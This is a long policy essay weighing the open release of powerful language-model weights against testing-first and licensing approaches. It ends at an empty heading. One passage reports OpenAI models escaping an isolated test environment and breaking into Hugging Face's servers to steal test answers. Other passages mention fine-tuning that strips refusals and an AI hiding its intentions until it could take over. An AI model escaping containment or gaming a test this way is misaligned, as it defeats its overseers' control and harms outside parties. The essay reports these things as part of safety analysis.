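# Releasing powerful open-weight language models: the risks, how misuse could be tracked, and the case for a licensing foundation

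## What it means to release a language model's weights

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It calculates each prediction using a very long list of numbers called weights. Before training, these numbers are random and the output is gibberish. Training runs the model over trillions of words, compares each prediction with the word that actually followed, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct word more likely. The model's abilities in grammar, chemistry or computer code all come from these numbers, so anyone with the weights and a large enough computer can run the model.

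OpenAI and Anthropic, which make GPT and Claude, do not release the weights of their best models. Outsiders can use these closed models only through the maker's service or one the maker has approved. Other companies release open-weight models, posting the weights on a model hub, a website such as Hugging Face where anyone can download them.

### What a download contains

The weights are distributed as ordinary files. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes a family of six models from a university in Abu Dhabi. The smallest takes up 2.2 gigabytes and fits on a phone. The largest takes up 758 gigabytes, or two bytes for each of its 379 billion weights. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights in a more compact format. The download is 1.56 terabytes (TechNews, *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營*, 2026), which fits on a single hard disk from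 an electronics shop.

A user who has the model's files can run it without asking anybody, examine its inner workings, compress it, retrain it, build a product on it and pass on copies. A hospital or a bank can keep its records on its own machines instead of sending them to an AI company. But the largest models are expensive to run. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the chips needed for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, at $200,000 or more even in compressed form, while a small offshoot of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, runs on a personal computer. People who can't afford the hardware can rent it by the hour or pay a hosting service, which runs open-weight models for customers on its own computers.

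The weights reveal little about how the developer produced them. NVIDIA offers Moonshot's Kimi K3 to its own customers, yet its information page for the model lists the size of the training data, and how Moonshot collected and labelled it, as "Undisclosed" (NVIDIA, 2026). *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers need the training data to trace where a model's biases come from, or to find out whether the model was trained on the questions in a test.

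*K2-Horizon*, by contrast, published its weights along with 21.6 terabytes of training data (nearly thirty times the size of the largest model), 380 checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at intermediate stages), the logs of 58 training runs, and the code. Few developers release this much. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided the information about its data that the usual definition of open source requires.

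### From internal use to full release

A maker therefore has more than two options. In order of how much it gives away, they run roughly as follows.

| Level of access | What outsiders get | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing | Google's Flamingo |
| The maker's own service | Answers to their requests, through an app or through code, and sometimes fine-tuning on the maker's computers | Claude 4, GPT-5 |
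| Vetted access | Early or deeper access, for people the maker has chosen | Auditors who test a model before its launch |
| Download on conditions | The weights, under a licence that sets limits | Llama 4, Kimi K3 |
| Free download | The weights, under a permissive licence, which allows almost any use | DeepSeek R1, OpenAI's gpt-oss |
| Full release | The weights, the code and the training data | K2-Horizon |

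Real releases do not always fit one row. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has a similar scale and gives BLOOM its own level, because BLOOM's makers published the weights, data and code but forbade certain uses. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) places NVIDIA's Nemotron models partway to full release, because NVIDIA publishes much, but not all, of their training data. The term "open source" belongs in the last row of the table, which covers models whose makers release the code and either the training data or a full account of it, though the formal definitions differ on the details.

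The conditions on a download can be light. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 lets anyone run, alter and sell the model. If a business sells access to language models and, together with its affiliates, takes in more than $20 million in a year, it needs a separate agreement before any commercial use. Very large products must display the name "Kimi K3".

Vetting users reliably limits access only while the maker keeps the weights to itself. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted a copy publicly. Kapoor and colleagues take the episode as evidence that limits on who may download a model are hard to enforce. In a staged release, the maker gives access to a few people, then to more, and publishes the weights last, if at all.

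### Fine-tuning, and three facts about open weights

Much of the value of an open-weight model, and much of the worry about it, comes from fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Suppose a hospital wants a model that turns doctors' dictated notes into tidy records. It collects two thousand old notes, each with the record a clerk wrote from it. A training program gives the model a note, checks how likely the model was to produce the clerk's wording, and shifts the weights to make that wording more likely. After a few passes through the examples, the model writes records in the hospital's format. The hospital can do this without the original training data or the maker's help.

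Fine-tuning every weight of a very large model takes a lot of hardware. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that Llama 3.1 405B requires 3.25 terabytes of memory, about as much as forty high-end chips hold. Methods that need less hardware leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra numbers used alongside them.

The same procedure works whatever the examples contain. If someone replaces the hospital's notes with requests the model refuses, each paired with a compliant answer, the model learns to stop refusing.

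The argument over open release turns on three facts.

**A release cannot be recalled.** *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. A model hub can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues think deters many casual users, but people who have already downloaded it keep their copies. The developer also cannot force anyone to install a corrected version. Permanence can help research, though. Kapoor and colleagues note that makers of closed models regularly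 retire old ones, after which nobody can repeat experiments run on them.

**The maker usually cannot see how people use an open-weight model.** Every request to a closed model passes through computers that the maker or its partner controls, so the company can keep logs, look for abuse and close accounts. People run open-weight models on their own machines, on general-purpose rented computers, or through a hosting service. Kapoor and colleagues observe that the maker does not see what users ask in any of these settings unless it makes special arrangements. Hosting services do know which models they are running, though, and could cooperate with the maker. For the hospital with its confidential records, this lack of oversight is a reason to choose an open-weight model.

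**Anyone can alter the model.** Some safeguards are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, and a user who runs the model on their own computer can leave them off. Others, such as a trained habit of refusing, are in the weights, and fine-tuning can remove them. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. Users also get around a closed model's safeguards with cleverly worded requests, and where the maker sells fine-tuning as a service, customers can use it to weaken the model's refusals. But the maker of a closed model can notice this and respond. When somebody strips the safeguards from an open-weight model, the maker will probably never find out, and could not withdraw that copy if it did.

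### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3

The first prominent argument about releasing weights concerned GPT-2. In February 2019 OpenAI published only the smallest version because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Meta released LLaMA in February 2023 and Llama 2, for general download, that July. Open models were then well behind closed ones. The research firm SemiAnalysis averaged results from four tests, setting the era's best result on each at 100, and Llama 2 scored 39.9 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024 DeepSeek V3 was almost level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 94.1 against 95.5. A month later DeepSeek released R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks, and in August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight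 language models since GPT-2. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* introduced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, saying it still trailed the strongest closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol, but beat the others in the company's tests. At first Kimi K3 was available only through Moonshot's own services. The company released the weights on 27 July, as Chang (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*.

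### How far open models trail

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) bases these figures on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale.

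An open model's lag is the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Ergo scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

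This kind of lag grows by a day every day and drops whenever a better open model comes out, so the date of the measurement matters. Comparing models on the day of their release avoids this problem, and the lags Raschka reports on that basis follow no steady trend: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Ergo. He also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the lag behind the most capable models in existence is longer.

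Other measurements give somewhat larger gaps. The research group Epoch AI finds an average of four months since January 2026 on its own index, and Mozilla gets 4.4 months based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. The choice of tests makes a bigger difference. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at four to six months on tests with public questions and at eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Heavier tuning of open models to the public tests could explain this pattern, although makers of closed models can tune to them too. Three months is therefore best read as the low end of the range. The lag in a particular skill, such as hacking, may also differ from the lag on a general index.

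If gaps of this size persist, within a year people will be able to download models that can do most of what today's publicly available closed models can. The developers of the downloaded models won't be able to monitor how they are used or recall them. There are three main views on how to respond.

Supporters of open release want governments to encourage it because, they argue, downloadable models spread innovation across the whole economy. Nvidia, Microsoft, Palantir and Meta urged this in a letter a week after Kimi K3's debut (Shepard (2026), *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*). Supporters of testing first want makers to find out what harm a model could help someone do before releasing it, and to keep the weights of dangerous models private. Supporters of a licensing foundation want a large non-profit to prepare data, train models and license both to commercial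 developers on terms it sets.

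## The case for releasing powerful models openly

The best-known statement of this view is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter published by 25 companies and organisations on 24 July 2026. The US government was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3, and the signatories urged it to support open models instead. They do not oppose closed models as such. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted the letter by saying "The world needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models", as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*.

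The letter's first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mozilla and Hugging Face. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August, and Microsoft (2026), which hosts a copy of the letter, reported more than 270 the next day. Google signed after the launch. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, listed it among the absentees on launch day. Axios, in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, reported that it signed over the weekend. Google is missing from the original 25 names but appears on Microsoft's later list.

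OpenAI was also absent at first, but Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) listed it among 32 signatories the next day. Earlier that week, Axios's *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* had reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI's warning and its signature are just about compatible. It told Axios that it supported open source within a national framework, which it did not describe, and the letter opposes prohibition and "premature restrictions" without rejecting all rules. Anthropic never signed, and replied that it had not advocated a ban.

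### Access, competition and control

The signatories first argue that open weights give more organisations access to powerful models. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, which is far more than most startups, universities and public bodies can afford. With open weights, these organisations can build on a model that someone else has paid to train, and use the most expensive models only for the hardest work. According to Mozilla's comparison, the best open model in September 2026 cost 60% as much as the leading closed one and scored three points lower on an index of general ability.

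A cheap model can still be hard to use. Mozilla's survey of developers found that 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. Developers most often complained about computing costs, followed by security and compliance.

The second argument is that open models increase competition. Any hosting service can offer the same open-weight model, so hosting services have to compete on price, and so do the makers of chips and applications. In September 2026 the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, made a similar case with the Open Forum for AI, a group led by Carnegie Mellon University. The Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) credits open models with promoting competition through local control and lower costs. The two groups want freedom from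 restriction, and they also call for investment in American open models and for new partners from industry, universities and government.

Investment matters because the low prices that benefit users leave the makers of open models short of money. *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (Open Source Initiative) cites Mozilla's finding that open models account for 20% of usage by volume of text but only 4% of revenue. (Mozilla's announcement in July put open models' share of usage at about a third.) *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety.

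The letter also defends distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of copying an American model this way to build Kimi K3, which a Moonshot executive denied. The signatories call distillation a normal technique and want targeted laws against unlawful copying.

Their third argument is that customers gain control. A business that builds on a closed model depends on one supplier's prices, rules and decisions about when to retire the model. Besides keeping its data and adapting the model, a business with its own copy can stay on one version for as long as it likes or run the model offline, as the Open Source Initiative points out in *Openness Made All of This Possible*.

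### Security and the Hugging Face breach

The signatories' other arguments concern security. They argue that defenders need comparably capable models to detect and rehearse attacks, because attackers already use advanced AI. They add that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", whereas many independent teams can examine an open-weight model. They also argue that if the world relies on a few closed models, each is a single point of failure.

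On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible: GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased prototype. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with their refusals reduced and its usual filters off. They escaped from the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers to steal the answers to the test.

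Hugging Face's investigators first gave the attack records to leading closed models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports that AI analysis of more than 17,000 recorded events took hours instead of the usual days. Neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in it left the company's systems.

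This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need an open-weight model, but some supporters have overstated it. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) says that Hugging Face could analyse the attack and fix the problem "only because" it had open models. Hugging Face credited GLM-5.2 only with the analysis, and added that its experience was no argument against safeguards on hosted models. Closed providers can also approve defenders in advance, and OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its programme for vetted security users. But a company that hasn't joined such a programme before an attack may lose time.

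The breach offers mixed evidence about closed models. OpenAI kept the weights private and still lost control of what the models did. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion but could not tell which model was behind it until OpenAI came forward, and even then outsiders depended on the company for the details. Helen Toner, head of a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, said that OpenAI should share "far more", as Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*.

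But none of this makes open release safer. The models escaped through a flaw in other software, which outsiders could not have found by studying the weights. OpenAI was able to deactivate the prototype, encrypt it and bar its researchers from using it, but nobody could have done that for every copy of a published model. The models' safeguards had also been reduced when they escaped, and anyone with an open model's weights can reduce its safeguards too.

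Claude Fable 5, a closed model, is a clearer example of a single point of failure. A US export-control order shut it down in June 2026. The Next Web reported that about 100 cybersecurity leaders called on the government to reverse the decision, and Anthropic objected that other models had the same capability. Customers who had built on Claude Fable 5 lost it through no fault of their own. A company running downloaded weights would not have depended on a supplier to keep its model running.

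Open weights, however, protect users less well from a flaw in a popular model than from the failure of a supplier. The Open Source Initiative cites Hugging Face figures showing that about 200 models, or 0.01% of those on the site, account for nearly half of all downloads. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) warns that when many products rely on a few open models, a flaw in one model can cause failures in all the products built on it at once.

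### What the signatories concede

The letter describes the risks of open weights as "real and distinct". Its signatories accept that developers can't control weights once they are released, and that altered versions are difficult to trace or reverse. In response, they propose helping defenders and basing protections on "real and demonstrated harms". They also ask the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, and to pay for shared datasets and testing tools.

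The concession is hard to reconcile with the demand for demonstrated harm. The maker of a closed model can restrict it after the first incident, but once an open-weight model has proved dangerous, it is too late to withdraw the copies. So the letter's approach works best where defenders can adapt quickly, or where the released model adds little to what attackers already have. The signatories assert that defenders will benefit but do not try to measure whether attackers would benefit more.

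### Benefits the letter leaves out or barely mentions

Some safety research is impossible without a model's weights. A closed service usually gives researchers only the model's answers. To find out how the model reached an answer, they need to record the numbers it calculates in producing it, change some of them and see how the output changes. Staff at a closed laboratory can do this work on their own models, but outsiders can't repeat it unless the company gives them access. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists easier safety research among the benefits of open weights. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

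The letter treats control of data mainly as a commercial advantage, but that control also protects personal privacy. Someone can discuss an illness or a legal problem with a model on their own device without sending the conversation to a company.

Open release could also help speakers of small languages. Tse and colleagues note that closed developers may not prioritize these languages, and that open weights make it easier for others to adapt models to them. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. It also describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phone, without a signal.

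These last examples involve specialised or small models, which hardly anyone proposes to restrict. Bengio and colleagues judge that the benefits of release may outweigh the added risk when a model is not capable enough to be dangerous. It is harder to tell which benefits require a model near the frontier. Defending against advanced attackers and studying how the most capable systems behave probably require one, but translating a clinic's leaflets probably does not.

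Another concern is private power over a basic technology. The letter treats concentration mostly as an economic problem, citing less competition, higher prices and critical technology "in the hands of a few providers". Many supporters of openness worry more broadly that a few companies will decide who may use AI and for what. Mozilla's 2023 *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to believe that only tight proprietary control could protect society.

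For poorer countries, the same worry extends to foreign power. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites research finding that only 39 countries host public cloud computing centres, and that 30 of those offer the chips AI needs. Most governments cannot train a frontier model, so they can either adapt a downloaded one or rent access from abroad. Gomes argues that restrictions with no supervised alternative would deepen dependence on foreign providers and push some users towards services that nobody monitors. He accepts that open weights, while giving countries independence, also let people remove safeguards.

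Open release may not spread power very far by itself, because somebody still has to pay for the training. Scott (2026) faults both sides of the industry on this point in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*.

### How far models resemble open-source software

The signatories expect open weights to repeat the success of open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, says open-source software succeeded because anyone can inspect the code, find flaws and fix them.

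Weights are much harder to inspect than source code. A programmer can find the line of code that causes a fault and rewrite it, but none of a model's billions of numbers is marked as the cause of a bad answer. Researchers can test the model and retrain it, but they often cannot tell whether they have removed a fault or only hidden it. The Open Source Initiative itself acknowledges part of this problem, warning that users may be unable to fully audit, improve or secure a model without its training data and code.

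Flaws in open-weight models are also hard to repair, because nobody has to install a corrected version. The same is true of open-source software, and many servers run old versions. But the owner of a vulnerable server has a reason to install the repair, since they are a likely victim of the flaw, while someone using a model to plan an attack has a reason to keep the version that helps them.

Supporters can reply that outsiders learn even less about a closed model. Releasing weights without the training data is worse than full openness but better than offering a service that returns only text. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* adds that most users can audit and customise a model without being able to reproduce its training. This is a fair answer for accidental faults, such as a bias or a recurring error, which the people running the model usually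 want to fix, but it does not help with deliberate misuse, because the user does not want the model fixed.

### Who stands to gain

Companies on both sides of the argument have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips, and every additional model creates demand for them. It also plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models, according to *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026). The same article describes Microsoft as hedging, since it is OpenAI's largest shareholder but also rents out computers that customers use to run open models. Meta can use free models to undercut its rivals' subscriptions. Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator back startups that could not afford to train a large model themselves.

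OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money by selling access to closed models, and cheap open alternatives threaten their prices. In July both were preparing to go public. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has suggested that the scrutiny they favour could amount to regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors.

Axios suggests that a company's business model helps predict its position. It is an imperfect predictor, since Google and OpenAI sell mostly closed models and still signed. The Open Source Initiative makes much the same case as Nvidia without having chips or cloud computing to sell, though it exists to promote open source.

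## The case for testing first and holding back dangerous models

Supporters of testing first think that what a model can do should determine how its developer releases it. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues set out this view early and in full in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They accepted that open release had so far done more good than harm, and thought the models of 2023 were probably not capable enough to pose the most extreme risks. But they expected models would soon be able to help people build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. They argued that developers should not publish the weights of such models, "at least not initially".

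Seger and colleagues' argument depends on whether a release helps attackers or defenders more. They accepted that publishing ordinary software tends to help defenders, but expected that as models improved, releasing them would come to help attackers more. Someone with the weights can remove safeguards and look for weaknesses at leisure, while safety researchers need a lot of time to find and repair each weakness.

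The words "not initially" allow for a later release, once people have built better defences. Until then, developers could widen access in stages, let researchers and auditors study the model under supervision, and give the public a say in its development and release. The authors suspected that some developers would not do this voluntarily, so they wanted governments to enforce safety measures through liability law, licensing or fines when the stakes were high enough.

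### Anthropic's call for mandatory testing

Anthropic set out its position on 27 July 2026, three days after the open letter. It denied wanting a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". It argued that stopping American companies from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because the people who misuse models are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

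Anthropic's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models, a risk it considers unrelated to open weights. It wants to prevent this by keeping advanced chips out of China and stopping large-scale distillation. Its next concern is that people will use models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will not do what their makers intend. To address these risks, it proposes mandatory testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. Anthropic would use the test results to determine whether open models are more dangerous.

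The company agreed with the letter's signatories that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, but it did not agree that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Its main example is biology. In computer security, the skill that finds a flaw also helps to repair it, and a software company can send the repair to millions of machines within hours. Defending against a new virus takes much longer. If a model could show someone how to turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, the attacker might need only a short time. The defenders would have to develop a vaccine, test it on people, manufacture it and distribute it, and a model cannot do much to speed up the later steps. Even Operation Warp Speed, the US government's crash programme for Covid-19 vaccines, needed most of 2020 to deliver the first doses and much of 2021 to reach most Americans.

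Anthropic presents this as a worry and wants testing to show whether it is justified. Testing can only partly settle that, because it can measure how much a model helps someone develop a weapon but not the speed of the response, which depends on laboratories, factories and health services.

### Why an open model should meet a lower danger threshold

Anthropic did not specify what result should stop a release. A more detailed scheme came in November 2026 from Z.ai, which publishes the weights of its best models, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. Tse and colleagues wrote it for models near the frontier and ask developers to weigh four factors, for example when a model can write working attacks on hospital software.

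- **Deployment environment** means where and how people run the model, and with what protections. For an open-weight model, the developer has to allow for computers anywhere, with no protections at all.
- **Threat source** means who or what might cause the harm. It includes accidents as well as attackers, who range from ordinary users with ready-made tricks to organisations with as much money and expertise as a developer.
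- **Enabling capability** means what the model can do without additional safeguards, and especially whether it supplies the step an attacker could not manage alone.
- **Societal resilience** means how well society can withstand and recover from the harm. Here it would include how quickly hospitals repair their software and whether they can treat patients while their computers are down.

A model crosses the threshold when the combined danger from the environment, the threat source and the capability exceeds what society can absorb. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable in two years, if hospitals have improved their security by then. Tse and colleagues recommend judging the factors together rather than testing each one separately. This suits a varied set of risks, but two careful developers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model,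 and nobody could easily show which was wrong.

The threshold for dangerous abilities should be lower for an open-weight model because users can remove its safeguards. A company can assess a closed model as customers will use it, with filters on and staff watching for abuse. The developer of an open-weight model has to assess the most that a skilled, well-funded person could get out of it by altering the weights. Other attackers don't need that skill, because one professional team can strip the safeguards and publish the altered model.

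Tests in which an evaluator asks questions and grades the answers show only the minimum a model can do. Tse and colleagues want developers to attack their own model before release, by fine-tuning it for harmful tasks and editing its weights, and to give outside auditors full access. Developers should test again whenever they change the training data, the tools the model can use or the way they release it. Open-weight models that surpass the best closed ones need the most thorough testing, while those well below the frontier need only a simplified version.

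### Three zones and what each allows

The assessment places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Judgement | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that others have altered for harmful purposes | Publish the weights, with documentation, and follow their effects through whatever feedback is available |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting platforms take further measures | Release in stages, give access to vetted researchers and auditors or for approved uses, or offer the model through a service while deciding about the weights |
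| Red | The model crosses a line set for a particular danger, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks | Suspend or postpone the release and assess the model again |

Open and closed models differ most in the yellow zone. The maker of a closed model can manage a yellow-zone risk by checking customers' identities and filtering their requests. Those controls end when the weights become public, so the developer of a yellow-zone model holds the weights back for now. If a model is found to belong in the red zone after its weights are released, the only protection left is other people's defences.

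Each release may add a small risk that looks acceptable by itself, but these risks can add up. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the threshold periodically, not only when they have a new model to assess.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

The framework's example of good practice is Z.ai's own release of GLM-5.3. On 14 August 2026, the company introduced the model and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. This ability was partly deliberate, since Z.ai had trained the model on hacking tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But *GLM-5.3* (Z.ai, 2026), the model card that accompanies the weights, acknowledges that the ability "developed faster than we expected".

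Tse and colleagues describe a release in three steps, first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group, and finally as downloadable weights. With GLM-5.3, the first two steps overlapped. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai reserved the most sensitive hacking features for vetted partners and trained the model to reject malicious requests. But SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) reports that paying subscribers could use the model through Z.ai's coding service on launch day. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

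Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory before Z.ai had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying the release of model weights. Z.ai said it had used the two-week delay for additional safety evaluation, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The model card gives scores on sixteen capability benchmarks but no findings from that evaluation, so it is hard to tell what the delay achieved.

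In the framework's terms, Z.ai treated GLM-5.3 as a yellow-zone model for two weeks and then as a green one. The risk, or the estimate of it, should have fallen in between. Defenders may have used the time to fix flaws. On launch day Z.ai opened a public list of 2,436 flaws found in 269 open-source projects, and it offered to scan other projects for their maintainers. Each flaw that maintainers fixed before 28 August left one fewer for an attacker with the weights to exploit. But two weeks is not long to fix thousands of flaws, many of them in software that volunteers maintain.

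Testing holds back a dangerous model, rather than just delaying it, only if some result would stop the developer from publishing it. Z.ai announced the length of its delay before it had finished testing. GPT-2 in 2019 and gpt-oss in 2025 were also delayed for safety reasons and then published. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models and have set no date for lifting the requirement.

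Z.ai kept little control over GLM-5.3 once the delay ended. Its licence requires a security review only of companies with more than $10 billion in yearly revenue that want to offer the model as a service. The company acknowledged that it could not otherwise control what people did with the weights. Hugging Face has counted more than 410,000 downloads of the model in a month.

### Who sets the standard

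Z.ai wrote the test, judged its own model and helped write the framework that commends the result. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) want government AI safety institutes, rather than developers, to set the danger thresholds and testing methods, working with specialists in fields such as biosecurity. They think formal international standards would be even better but would take too long to write.

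Their scheme also has more levels of access between open and closed. Most models would remain free to download. A frontier model that exceeded a threshold but had clear scientific value would go only to researchers who had proved their identity, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank admit approved users. Other researchers could run experiments on a model in a sandbox, a closed-off environment, without receiving the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these levels, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

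The sandbox is safer than the verified download because the weights never leave the maker's control. Downloaded weights can leak, as those of Meta's first LLaMA model did. Stricter checks and smaller groups would make a leak less likely, but one careless or dishonest recipient could still cause one. However, some experiments need more freedom than a maker will allow in a sandbox.

A shared standard matters because one developer's restraint achieves little if another publishes a similar model. Özcan and colleagues point out that in 2025 Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 as potentially helpful to people building chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, scored higher on general benchmarks. The two companies treated models of similar general ability differently, though R1 may not have been as dangerous, since general benchmarks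 do not measure help with weapons. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to countries, saying that testing would have to include China to be effective. It considers this possible because biological weapons made with AI would threaten China too.

### Waiting for the first serious harm

Scott Alexander shares many of these fears but would not campaign for restrictions yet. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), he argues that the public resists preparing for a threat and then overreacts once it has done some damage. Pre-emptive action is therefore worth its political downsides only where the first disaster would come too late to learn from. He thinks this is true of a takeover by a superintelligent AI, since such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready. With hacking, he expects that criminals would cause billions of dollars in damage and governments would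 then ban open weights. He expects much the same of bioterrorism. On Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by people not acting for a state, the median number of deaths is zero, and he argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He thinks an anthrax mailing that killed two people instead of one would be enough to bring in restrictions. In the meantime, he thinks supporters of open weights deserve a chance to prove him wrong, because a model that users truly own would protect them from dependence on a few companies.

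Alexander identifies the main weakness himself. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so quickly, that nobody may attempt an attack while AI makes attacks only slightly deadlier. The first AI-assisted attack could then be catastrophic.

The chance of a warning depends on how often attempts occur and how quickly AI makes them more dangerous. Suppose that attempts occur at random, once every two years on average, and that AI takes a year to go from doubling an attack's effectiveness to multiplying it a thousandfold. The chance of no attempt during that year, and so no warning, is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. Alexander replies that AI will also make attempts more frequent. With two a year, the chance of no warning falls to e^(−2), or about 14%. But if progress also speeds up, so that the dangerous interval lasts only three months, the chance returns to 61%. These rates are invented, but the same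 relationship holds for other rates. His strategy works if attempts multiply faster than the interval shrinks, and nobody has good figures for either.

Many attempted attacks would also fail unnoticed and so give no warning. In other cases, investigators would have to discover that a model had helped, which is difficult when the attacker ran it on a private computer. A ban would also have to come before somebody publishes a model capable of mass harm.

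Alexander's other reply is that hacking alone will alarm people enough, but the hacking would have to be severe. In August 2026, according to Axios, researchers at the company Dream reported that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Z.ai still published GLM-5.3 about two weeks later. A response to hacking might also produce rules that cover only hacking and leave biological risks unaddressed.

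His reasoning is a stronger argument against a ban than against testing. A testing rule faces much less organised opposition, and Anthropic describes the idea as close to a consensus. Building good tests and training people to run them also takes years, so a government that waits for the first attack will have few tools for deciding which models to restrict. Özcan and colleagues warn that waiting for clear evidence of harm "could be a costly mistake".

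### What tests can miss

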